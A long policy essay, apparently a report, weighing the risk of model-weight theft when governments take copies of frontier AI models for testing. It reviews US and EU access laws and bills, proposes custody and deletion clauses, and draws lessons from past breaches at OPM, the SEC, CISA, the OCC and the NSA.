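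A better argument is that testing itself helps, because officials need to know what models can do to decide which ones deserve the most protection. The Cipher Brief article warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about American companies' unreleased models than US leaders do. The playbook bill would have the NSA learn about AI capabilities from documents, interviews and visits, which is safer than direct access but relies heavily on what developers choose to disclose. Testing would give officials a more independent view, but it would make the weights safer only if the government used the results to give the most capable models more protection.

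The objectors also reply that a copy of the weights is exposed from the day it reaches the agency, whereas the promised help, such as red teams and vetting, depends on budgets and staff. Mitch and colleagues report that CISA lost red-team staff in early 2025 and that the agency responsible for security clearances had a substantial backlog. Congress let the legal authority for the chemical plant screening programme expire in 2023. The researchers' interviewees said that government threat information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that they found the number of agencies involved confusing.

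CISA's staffing could improve. In November 2026 Senate appropriators proposed more than $60 million for the agency to fill critical positions, according to MeriTalk, and Gottheimer himself has urged Congress to ensure it has enough staff. But if that help came two years after the government received its copy of the weights, they would be more exposed in the meantime.

A law could deal with the timing by putting security duties first. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024), a bill that never passed, would have combined a government office for reviewing models with cybersecurity standards for developers. A better version would also bind the agency, for example by barring it from receiving a model until independent experts had tested its network, and by requiring it to report any breach to developers within a few days. Developers might accept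 compelled access more readily on these terms, because they would get something in return.

To win the argument against a particular law, objectors need to show that it would give someone new a copy of the weights or a tool that can access them, and that the risk of theft from the agency would be significant compared with the risk of theft from the developer. If they say that voluntary help would be enough, they should be able to point to developers that have accepted it and whose weights then became harder to steal.

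Supporters who rely on careful drafting need a statute that keeps the weights with the developer and that officials can't loosen later by regulation. They must also show that testers can still find what they are looking for. Supporters who rely on government help have a harder task. They need evidence that the help lowers developers' risk by more than the access adds, and a reason developers would not get the same help without the access.

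Red teams could supply some of that evidence. The government could have a team attack a developer's network before and after the help arrives, and compare how far the attackers get and how long the developer takes to notice. It could also have a team attack the network of any agency that wants a copy of the weights, before the agency receives one.

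## What laws and bills require developers to hand over

Most of the laws, orders and bills that would let governments test frontier models do not mention weights. They require or invite "access", which could mean a login to the model or a copy of its weights. The clearest exception is a Senate bill of September 2025 that lists weights among the things a government department may demand. Neither that bill nor the executive order behind the current US testing programme sets rules for storing a model or deleting it after the tests.

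### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). The bill applies as soon as a developer takes steps to start such a training run, so the duties begin long before release.

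Every covered developer would have to join an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and give the energy secretary, on request, whatever materials are "necessary to carry out the program". These may include the system's code, its training data, its weights, the software that runs it and detailed information about its architecture. The department could therefore hold everything a thief would need to use the model, apart from computing power.

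Under the bill, a developer that did not comply could not deploy its system and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no upper limit. A year of refusal would cost at least $365 million, nearly twice the reported cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra. The fine would apply even if the developer kept the model off the market, because refusing the request is itself a violation.

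So a developer must hand over the weights if the secretary asks for them. A developer could argue that a copy is not "necessary" when testers can do the same work remotely, but the bill has no procedure for contesting a request, and the daily fine could keep growing while a court decided. The secretary would need Congress to pass a joint resolution approving any change to the 10^26 threshold, but could demand the weights of any covered system with only a request.

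No clause in the bill covers custody of the material after the department receives it. The word "custody" appears only once, in the definition of deployment as providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". The programme would develop "recommended containment protocols", but those concern dangers that testing finds in the AI systems. It would also arrange outside assessments where feasible, so people from other organisations might handle the models. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill does not specify what would then happen to the weights.

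Other federal laws fill part of this gap. Agencies must already protect their information systems in proportion to the risk, and an official who discloses a company's trade secrets without authorisation commits a crime. The Department of Energy also has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons designs. But these general laws leave much of the detail to the agency and don't require it to return anything. Federal records law could even make it harder to return or delete weights, because agencies need approval to destroy records and weights received for a test might count as records.

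The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day the sponsors introduced it. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it. The political conditions for doing so have improved, because Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) and will hold at least 56 Senate seats. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts pressure for laws on frontier model safety, but adds that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

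### The American AI Security Act

According to MeriTalk, the bill that Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026 would require developers to give the NSA information about a model's training, safety tests and deployment plans, as well as access before release. Developers would have to repeat the process before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

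Whether "access" includes weights depends on the bill's definitions, which the published summaries do not reproduce. New Jersey 101.5 described it as "full access", but that is the reporter's phrase, not the bill's. MeriTalk's summary lists access to the models separately from the information that developers must supply, which is weak evidence that the bill requires a connection to the models rather than delivery of their files.

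Gottheimer's own words are not much help. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), issued five months before the bill, he said that models with dangerous capabilities "must be shared with the government and relevant critical infrastructure entities". He probably meant that entities such as water companies and power stations should be able to use the models, since he can hardly have meant that they should receive copies of the weights.

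The NSA would have 30 days for each review and could extend it once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This timetable slightly favours connecting to the developer's systems over installing the model on government hardware, because installing terabytes of weights takes time and the agency would lose its power to delay a release after 60 days. The time limit would matter less if the agency already had suitable machines.

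The timetable limits how long the NSA can delay a release, but it would not by itself limit how long the agency could keep a copy. Reviews could also overlap, because developers release models often. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to ITPro. If the bill had covered both models and the NSA had worked from copies, the agency could have had a copy of Opus 5.5 before it finished reviewing Mythos 5.1.

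The summaries mention no fine, so the main sanction they describe is a delayed release. The delay also gives the NSA some leverage over security, since it could in principle recommend that a developer protect its weights better before release. Testing would then lower the risk of theft. But the reviews, as MeriTalk describes them, cover what a model can do and not how well the developer guards it.

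The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee. It too will lapse in January unless Congress acts, though Gottheimer, a Democrat, will then be in the majority.

### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

The order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers, who face no penalty under the order if they decline. The text published by the White House provides for government access to "covered frontier models", which the NSA director identifies using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. The government would get access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

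The order contains more about protection than the U.S. Senate bill does. Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk covers the government's own staff, whom confidentiality promises alone would not stop. But the order does not define "appropriate", mention weights or require an agency to delete anything. The developer can close a testing connection when the 30 days end, but if the government holds a copy, somebody has to verify that it has been deleted.

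If an agency lost a developer's model, the developer could not rely on the order in court either because, like most executive orders, it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. The developer would need its own agreement with the agency, and its protection would depend on the terms. When the order came out, the law firm Ropes & Gray noted that the details of the protections "remain to be negotiated" and advised developers to examine the terms carefully before opting in. It also warned that non-American developers might hesitate to submit models to a foreign signals intelligence agency, which could raise security concerns in their home countries.

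Agencies were supposed to finish the framework within 60 days. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, puts its completion in early August and criticises the administration for keeping it secret. Its author, Adam Conner, wrote in October that the framework was still unpublished and that which models it covers was an open question. Until the government publishes the terms, outsiders cannot tell whether a participating developer may insist on a connection.

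Conner and other critics call the system licensing in practice, despite an express statement in the order that it does not create a licence. They point mostly to the June directive against Anthropic, which took the form of export controls, and to OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 two weeks later. OpenAI limited the preview to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to start that way. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

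The critics infer that developers now need permission. Supporters of the programme can reply that OpenAI agreed to the request and that the controls on Anthropic did not last. The Commerce Department fully rescinded them at the end of June, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), but it reserved the right to reconsider, so the threat of controls remains. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of legal limits.

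The steps in this account all concern who may use a model and when, and none is a demand for weights. The government could use the same pressure to obtain weights, though, and a secret framework would make that hard to notice. A programme that developers are afraid to refuse poses a similar theft risk to a compulsory one, except that a statute would at least have to state what the government can ask for.

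Lau and colleagues note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the order by proposing mandatory third-party testing. Three years earlier, Anthropic had resisted giving weights to British officials. The two positions are compatible if the testers don't need a copy of the weights.

### The White House request about the British institute

In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them, according to Mint, citing a Politico report. A senior official said the administration wanted to review the models and secure US systems before the companies shared the models with American partners. The official also gave the reason "Because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy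 for every new frontier model.

Neither Mint nor ITPro reports that weight theft was part of the reason. The stated concern seems to have been that a new model might find flaws in American systems, and the government wanted to fix them before anyone abroad could use the model. A foreign tester could also find those flaws through ordinary access to the model, so the concern would apply even if the weights never left the developer. Mint suggests the request could reflect worry about giving foreign governments access to powerful models, but this is the outlet's interpretation. British officials quoted by the Financial Times saw a "wider protectionist shift" in the American industry when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 earlier in the month.

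The official said the policy concerned the order in which governments receive models. Washington had evidently not blocked every model, since the British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and British access resumed in October. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

According to the security objection, one government's demand for access invites others. Here Washington tried to make Britain wait, which would reduce the number of testers for a while. But Washington had no law behind its request and could not stop Britain from passing an access law of its own. Conner also asks whether the unpublished framework restricts sharing models with other governments. If it does, it might limit the number of copies abroad, whether or not that was the intent.

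### Article 92 of the EU AI Act

The European Union can already compel access to models. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider complies with the Act when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that could spread across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model could pose such risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938.

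To evaluate a model, the Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is a connection to the developer's machines. The Commission must state the purpose, the deadline and the fines for refusal in its request. Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission chooses the amount up to that maximum, whereas S. 2938 sets a minimum fine.

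Article 92 does not mention weights. It lists interfaces first, and the natural reading is that evaluators connect to the model where it is. But it also covers "further appropriate technical means", which is open-ended, and source code, which a company hands over or shows, so the clause already allows more than a connection to the model. A thief could not run the model from source code without the weights, but the code could reveal the architecture and so make stolen weights easier to use.

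Under Article 74 of the Act, national authorities can see the source code of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, only if they need it and other forms of checking have proved insufficient. Article 92 has no equivalent restriction on access to source code or weights.

Article 78 of the Act sets general rules on custody. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures", and must delete it as soon as they no longer need it. The limit on requests gives a provider a good argument against handing over weights when a connection would be enough. Neither S. 2938 nor the American order contains a deletion duty. But Article 78 sets no fixed deadline for deletion, requires no proof of it, and does not oblige the Commission to tell a provider about a break-in.

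The Commission may also appoint independent experts to do the evaluations, so access can extend beyond its own staff. The Act requires the Commission to adopt implementing rules on how evaluations work and how it involves these experts. Those rules could require evaluators to work on the provider's machines, without any change to the Act. The Act's timetable allowed the Commission to use its Article 92 powers from 2 August 2026.

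### American bills that rely on other powers

Congress is also considering strict laws that would not give an agency the weights. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act grew out of the draft Great American AI Act (GAAIA), which would have outside auditors examine developers. The draft would also require developers to publish safety frameworks that cover the protection of weights and to report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Developers could redact details from published reports for cybersecurity reasons, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Crowell & Moring adds that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

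The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. A shutdown order would not stop a copy stolen from an agency, because the company can switch off only its own machines.

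Neither bill had become law by late November. Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act, and the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Officials would learn about dangerous capabilities less directly under these bills than through testing, since auditors and incident reports depend heavily on the developer's own information. But the bills show that Congress can threaten heavy penalties, and even halt a model, without requiring developers to hand over the weights.

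| Text and status | What the government may obtain | Must the weights leave the developer? | Penalty | Storage, return and deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Senate bill) | Code, training data, weights, architecture | Yes, if the energy secretary asks | At least $1 million a day, and no deployment | No clause |
| American AI Security Act (House bill) | Access for the NSA, with information on training and tests | Not settled by the published summaries | Release generally waits for NSA recommendations | Not described in the summaries |
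| Executive Order 14409 (in force, voluntary) | Access for up to 30 days | Not specified; the framework is unpublished | None in the order | "Appropriate" protection, no deletion clause |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 (in force) | Access through interfaces or other technical means, including source code | Not mentioned | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Article 78 requires cybersecurity measures, and deletion once the need ends |
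| Great American AI Act draft (basis of the FRONTIER Act) | Published reports, audits, incident reports | No such duty described | Up to $1 million a day | Published reports may omit sensitive details |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | Incident reports and the power to order a shutdown | No such duty described | Up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | Not described |

### Custody clauses that would answer the objection

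A bill meant to address the security objection would start by defining access as the use or inspection of a model on machines the developer controls. In S. 2938, Congress could do this by removing the weights from the list of materials the secretary may request. The American AI Security Act would need the definition in the statute itself, so that the Commerce Department could not widen it later.

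Agencies will sometimes want a copy of a model, particularly for classified tests that cannot run on a company's servers. For these cases, the bill could adopt the last-resort rule from Article 74 of the EU AI Act. An official would have to state in writing which test requires a copy and why remote access would not be enough. Someone outside the agency, such as a judge, would then have to approve the request.

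Before the agency received the copy, its network would have to meet a security standard at least as strict as the developer's, and independent experts would have to test the network. The AI security playbook bill in the U.S. House already mentions most of the topics such a standard would cover. Its passage on a hypothetical government AI project lists protecting weights, vetting staff, controlling network access and countering espionage. The bill treats these as topics for a study, but an access law could make them conditions for receiving a model. The law should also limit the copy to named people and forbid the agency from passing it to contractors, other agencies or foreign governments without the developer's consent.

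A deletion clause needs a deadline, such as two weeks after the review ends, and should cover backups and any versions the testers modified. An outside inspector would have to confirm the deletion, and the clause would have to override federal records law. The bill could also require the developer to preserve the tested version for several years and reopen access on request, so that officials could answer questions raised by a later incident without keeping a copy themselves.

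The agency would also have to tell the developer promptly about any suspected breach, perhaps within 72 hours. Intelligence agencies might resist, because a warning can reveal how they detected an intruder. The clause could let them withhold their detection method while still requiring them to disclose the breach.

Finally, the developer needs a right to suspend access after a breach without being fined. Under S. 2938 as introduced, a company that stopped cooperating because of a breach at the Energy Department would owe at least $1 million a day. A developer might abuse this right to avoid an unwelcome test, so the suspension should last only until an independent inspector examines the agency's network, with a deadline of a few weeks. Developers should be able to enforce all these duties in court, which Executive Order 14409 does not allow.

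## How well agencies have protected what companies had to give them

American companies already have to give the government many of their secrets, including financial records, the security plans of chemical plants and banks' assessments of weaknesses in their own networks. How well agencies have protected those secrets is better evidence of how they would protect model weights than general impressions of government competence. There have been some serious thefts, mostly through ordinary lapses, and one intrusion in which encryption seems to have kept the data safe. The breach cited most often in arguments about government custody did not involve company secrets.

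### The Office of Personnel Management

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the federal government's human resources department, and in 2015 it also ran background checks for security clearances. That summer it disclosed that hackers had broken into its network. They had stolen the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former employees, the background investigations of 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million, according to the *Cyber Aware Case Study* from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies.

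Staff of a House committee spent a year reconstructing the OPM break-in, and the journalist Brian Krebs summarised their timeline in Krebs on Security (2016). In March 2014 a government response team warned OPM that data was leaving its network. OPM decided to watch the intruder before expelling him. On 7 May, while it was watching, a second intruder logged in with the credentials of a contractor, KeyPoint, and installed a back door. OPM expelled the first intruder on 27 May and believed it had cleared its network. It found the first sign of the second on 15 April 2015, after he had copied the background investigations, personnel files and fingerprints. The earliest known access was in July 2012, according to Identity Week's *OPM slammed in Congressional report on biometric leak*.

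The second intruder therefore had 343 days. At the slow, inconspicuous speed described earlier, about nine days per terabyte, he could have copied a one-terabyte model 37 times.

The CIA pulled officers out of the U.S. embassy in Beijing because of the theft, according to a Washington Post report cited by Krebs. The CIA ran its own background checks, so the Chinese government, which most accounts hold responsible for the theft, could look for CIA officers among the embassy staff who were missing from the stolen files. OPM's director also stepped down, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2015) notes.

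*The OPM Data Breach* (2016), by the House Oversight Committee's staff, concluded that OPM could have prevented the breach. It faulted the agency's leaders for ignoring repeated advice from their inspector general and for misleading the public about the damage. Federal rules had long required a second login step for remote users, but OPM introduced it only in early 2015. The staff thought that introducing it earlier would have shut the intruder out. The Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack* quotes their verdict that the breach was "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology".

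These were Republican staff investigating an agency under a Democratic president, so their language deserves some caution. But OPM's own inspector general had made similar complaints for years. In *Statement of the Honorable Patrick E. McFarland*, McFarland (2015) told senators that his office had found some of the same weaknesses as early as 2007. Eleven of OPM's 47 major systems were running without a valid authorisation, the formal sign-off that follows a security assessment. His auditors had also found servers and databases that were not on any inventory.

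His head of audits added in *Statement of Michael R. Esser* (2015) that none of the 47 major applications required staff to log in with a smart card. The auditors had recommended that OPM consider shutting down the unauthorised systems, but it shut none down. Esser also noted that agencies faced no penalty for failing to comply with federal information security law. That law would be one of the main protections for weights held under S. 2938, which has no storage rules of its own.

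OPM improved its security slowly after the breach. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* found that the agency still struggled to meet many requirements. By 2017 federal auditors reported better controls, but GAO's *Information Security* still called for more work.

OPM is an imperfect match for an agency that tests AI models. Its database served much of the government and held records on millions of people, so many employees and contractors needed access to it. A model is a handful of very large files that a small team would use for a few weeks. An agency could keep those files on an air-gapped network, one with no outside connection. OPM could hardly have done that with records it used every day, but it could have with old ones. At a hearing recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *OPM Data Breach Part II* (2015), a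 lawmaker asked why files on closed investigations were still online, since "If information isn't accessible on the network, it can't be hacked."

OPM's defenders also blamed its old technology, a problem a new testing facility would not have. McFarland accepted this only in part, because some of the breached systems were modern enough that OPM could have encrypted their data. Two other weaknesses could easily recur at a testing agency. The second intruder came in through a contractor, and the stolen personnel records were in a data centre that OPM shared with the Interior Department, according to the House Oversight Committee. Evaluators from several agencies may take part in AI tests, and a small testing centre might well rent space on another organisation's machines.

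### Company secrets held by regulators

Three other breaches are closer matches, because companies had given their secrets to a regulator.

Public companies file their financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) through a system called EDGAR. They can send a test filing first to check that EDGAR will accept the real one. The SEC (2019) alleged that a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, got around EDGAR's login controls in 2016 and copied test filings that contained unpublished earnings. Nextgov's *SEC charges nine in 2016 EDGAR hack, insider trading scheme* (2019) reports that he took thousands of them. Traders working with him bought and sold shares before at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016 and made at least $4.1 million.

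The intruders got in through a flaw in the software that handled test filings. The SEC's chairman, Jay Clayton, said the agency had patched the flaw promptly after discovering it, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *SEC Under Fire for Delayed Disclosure of Hacking Incident* (2017). But the agency had detected the intrusion in 2016, and Clayton, who took office in May 2017, did not learn of it until that August. He told the public in September. His request for a review led to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EDGAR System's Governance and Incident Handling Processes*.

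Some companies put real results in their test filings, which was not required, so the SEC's servers held secrets the agency did not need. A developer would make the same mistake by sending a full copy of a model for a test that needs only a connection. Private companies can be just as vulnerable as agencies. Before turning to EDGAR, Ieremenko had broken into newswires, which distribute companies' press releases. He went wherever he could get unpublished earnings, and a thief looking for weights would presumably do the same.

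The second case involves the cybersecurity agency CISA. Chemical plants used its online tool to file lists of their dangerous chemicals, assessments of their weak points and plans for guarding their sites. The Record described the contents as some of the country's most sensitive industrial information. In January 2024 an intruder got into part of the system, a device made by the software company Ivanti, and installed a webshell, a program for running commands on a machine remotely. The intruder used it several times over two days.

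CISA found the intrusion on 26 January, three days after it began, and took the system offline. Its *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* reports no evidence that the intruder got beyond the device or took any data. CISA had encrypted everything in the tool, and the intruder could not reach the keys. This is the agency's own account, and a lack of evidence doesn't prove that nothing was stolen. Still, it is the best example here of a second safeguard working after the first failed. Encryption would protect stored weights in the same way, but ordinary computers have to decrypt a model to run it, so an intruder who got in during a test might be able to read the weights.

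The programme's legal authority had lapsed the previous July, so CISA could no longer demand security plans from the plants, but six months later it still held the ones it had collected. A deadline for deleting them would have left the intruder much less to look for.

The third breach led some companies to change what they sent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, which send it financial data, cybersecurity reports and sometimes details of secret government investigations. On 11 February 2025 the agency learned of unusual activity between an administrative account and staff mailboxes, and it cut off the account the next day. The OCC (2025) announced in April that the emails included "highly sensitive information" about banks' finances. The acting Comptroller, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies".

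The intruders had been reading OCC email since June 2023, about 20 months, and may have seen more than 150,000 messages, according to Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack*. They used an administrative service account, according to an agency statement carried by ABA Banking Journal's *OCC issues statement for banks on recent data breach* (2025). A former OCC lawyer told Bloomberg that the account lacked multifactor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, but the OCC has not confirmed this. If true, this is embarrassing, because the agency had urged banks to use multifactor login, as Osterman Research's *Identity security weaknesses at The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) points out.

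*Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically, though OCC examiners working inside the banks kept their access. The banks in effect moved from sending copies to letting officials look at the data on bank premises, which is roughly the change that critics of government custody want for AI models. Bank of America was also reportedly using channels it thought safer, according to The Paypers' *Banks restrict data transfers to OCC amid cybersecurity concerns*.

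Citigroup changed nothing, reportedly because it was under an OCC legal order that subjected it to closer supervision. This is a single case, and Citigroup's managers may have had other reasons, but it fits the argument that compulsion makes theft more likely by taking away a company's freedom to stop cooperating. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, told Bloomberg that the banks' refusal signalled "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC".

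A second problem surfaced at the OCC on 25 February 2026, when an outside researcher reported a flaw in BankNet, the portal that banks use to communicate with the agency, and in related systems, including its large file transfer service. The OCC fixed it the next day, checked months of logs and concluded that nobody except the researcher had got in. Outside experts had reviewed BankNet and the transfer service after the 2025 breach, according to The Paypers. They may have missed the flaw, or someone may have introduced it later. The episode ended well because the agency had invited outsiders to report flaws, a cheap precaution that an AI testing centre could copy.

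In all three cases the companies waited a long time for a full account. CISA held its first webinar for the affected plants in late June 2024, almost five months after it found the intruder. It could not contact the plant workers whose details the companies had submitted, because it had never collected their addresses. S&P Global reports that many banks learned of the OCC breach from the press and that Hood did not write to them until 14 April. The OCC had published a brief notice in February, but Robertson and colleagues write that officials at first underestimated the damage.

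With early warning that someone had stolen its model, a developer could tell software companies which kinds of flaw the model is good at finding, or release a better model to defenders sooner. The duty to report a breach within 72 hours, suggested earlier for access laws, would require far faster notice than any of these agencies gave.

### The NSA's stolen hacking tools

The NSA, which would review new models under the American AI Security Act, is much better at keeping secrets than OPM. But in 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the NSA's most dangerous secrets, tools that exploited flaws in widely used software. The software's makers had not known about some of these flaws.

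One of the tools, EternalBlue, attacked Microsoft Windows. The NSA had known about the flaw it used for several years without telling Microsoft. Criminals and foreign governments could copy the tool like any other file. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used it to spread worldwide and lock the files of victims, including British hospitals. Outsiders also adapted one of the leaked tools to work against newer Cisco software, according to De Tomas Colatin's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*. A thief could similarly adapt stolen weights by training them further.

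Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw two months before WannaCry, so users who had installed it were safe from EternalBlue. Nobody could release a comparable fix for a stolen model, which could keep finding new flaws.

Nobody has publicly established how the tools got out. In September 2016 investigators were focusing on a theory that an NSA operative had carelessly left them on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them, four people with knowledge of the inquiry told Reuters (carried by Fortune, 2016). More than a year later the agency still didn't know whether it had been hacked, an insider had leaked the tools, or both, according to Sophos' *Shadow Brokers cause ongoing headache for NSA* (2017), citing The New York Times.

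Schneier on Security's *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (2017) argues that a state published the tools, because criminals would have used them to make money. It also notes that whoever published them had obtained the material years earlier. If so, the thieves could have gone on using it quietly, and the public might never have heard of the loss. A similar loss at the CIA became public in March 2017, when WikiLeaks began publishing documents about its hacking tools.

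One of the main defences of model weights is their size, but an NSA contractor took home many times as much data as a frontier model contains. Harold Martin, who was arrested in 2016, had removed some 50 terabytes over the years, while a frontier model takes up a few terabytes. He later pleaded guilty to keeping classified information. He had far longer to remove the data than a typical tester would have.

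Supporters of an NSA role can fairly answer that these losses are about a decade old. A hacking tool also has to leave the agency's network to work, whereas a model the NSA only evaluates can stay in one room. But the NSA wants frontier models for its own work as well as for testing. If analysts and operators started using the agency's copy, more people would handle it on more machines, exposing it to the kind of carelessness that investigators suspected in 2016.

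### Energy, Commerce and the audits

The Energy Department would hold the weights under S. 2938. In July 2025 hackers broke into the department's systems, including some at the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal, through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, a program for sharing documents inside an organisation. The department said the attack affected very few systems, and press reports at the time identified no loss of classified information.

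The civilian testing centre is part of the Commerce Department. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's email after forging credentials for Microsoft's cloud. A federal review board put most of the blame on Microsoft. Robertson and colleagues mention a third case, in which Chinese state hackers reached the Treasury's network through an outside provider and obtained unclassified documents and access to Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen's computer.

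All three intrusions exploited a supplier's product or service, and developers often use the same suppliers. An agency and a developer are therefore more likely to be robbed together, so a second copy adds less risk, as the earlier calculation showed. This reduction does not apply when an agency holds models from developers that use different suppliers.

Federal law requires inspectors general to assess their agencies' information security every year. For Energy and Commerce, legislators could ask for the figures that Esser gave for OPM, such as the number of systems without valid authorisation, the share of applications that require a smart card and the number of old recommendations still open. But these figures cover a whole department, and the weights would presumably be in one small part of it. The NSA might get more access than any other agency, but the public has the least information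 about its security because its assessments are largely classified.

### Secrets that seem to have stayed secret

Some trade secrets that companies had to give agencies appear to have been safe for decades. Pesticide makers must give the Environmental Protection Agency the full formula of each product, and drug makers must describe their manufacturing methods to the Food and Drug Administration. Officials who disclose such secrets can go to prison. The two agencies hold files on thousands of products, and companies rarely complain publicly that a competitor has obtained a formula from either agency.

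This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rival can often work out a drug's ingredients by buying and analysing it, and so has less reason to steal them from a regulator. Hackers did break into a regulator for more valuable information in 2020, when they copied documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine from the European Medicines Agency. Some of the documents later appeared online.

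Nuclear weapon designs are the most heavily guarded American secrets, though the government did not have to compel companies to hand them over, because its own laboratories and contractors developed them. Their protection failed badly at the start. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy. In 1999 a congressional committee concluded that China had stolen information about more recent American warheads, but experts disputed how much China had gained from it.

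Even so, there is no public sign that a terrorist group or a small state has obtained a complete American nuclear weapon design. Clearances, guarded sites and compartments, which limit each person to the information needed for the job, have probably helped a great deal. They are also expensive, and the US civilian centre that tests AI models has a budget of about $10 million a year. Stolen weights are easier to use than a stolen weapon design, because thieves can buy or rent computing power, but plutonium and enriched uranium are very hard to get.

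### Why a list of breaches gives no rate

| Holder | Way in | Time inside | Known loss | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM | Contractor's login (second intruder) | 343 days before detection | Files on millions of people | CIA officers left Beijing; the director stepped down |
| SEC | Flaw in test-filing software | Illegal trading ran from May to October 2016 | Thousands of test filings | At least $4.1 million in illegal profits |
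| CISA | Ivanti device | Up to 3 days | None found | Warnings to plants and their workers |
| OCC | Administrative account | About 20 months | Possibly more than 150,000 emails | Some banks cut back what they sent |
| NSA | Unknown | Unknown | Hacking tools | WannaCry |

This list shows how thefts happen but not how often, because it leaves out every agency that lost nothing in the same years. It also leaves out thefts that nobody noticed, and there may be many. Microsoft spotted the intruders in the OCC's email before the OCC did, more than a year after they got in.

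Estimating a theft rate requires a count of thefts and a count of the places where a theft could have happened. Suppose the SEC and OCC cases were the only thefts of compelled company secrets from US federal agencies between 2016 and 2025, and that 40 comparable stores of such secrets existed throughout those ten years. Two thefts in 400 store-years is a rate of 0.5% a year per store. If thefts are independent and equally likely in every store-year, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of thefts is about 0.24 to 7.2, which corresponds to a yearly risk of 0.06% to 1.8% per store.

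| Comparable stores (invented numbers) | Store-years, 2016–2025 | Yearly risk per store | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 2.0% | 0.24% to 7.2% |
| 40 | 400 | 0.5% | 0.06% to 1.8% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.02% to 0.7% |

The 2% assumed earlier for an agency with its own copy of the weights would therefore fit two thefts from ten stores. But nobody has counted the stores, and the estimate varies tenfold across the table. If half of all thefts go unnoticed, every figure in the last two columns doubles. Weights would attract more capable thieves than most filings do, which raises the risk, while a purpose-built facility with a few users would lower it.

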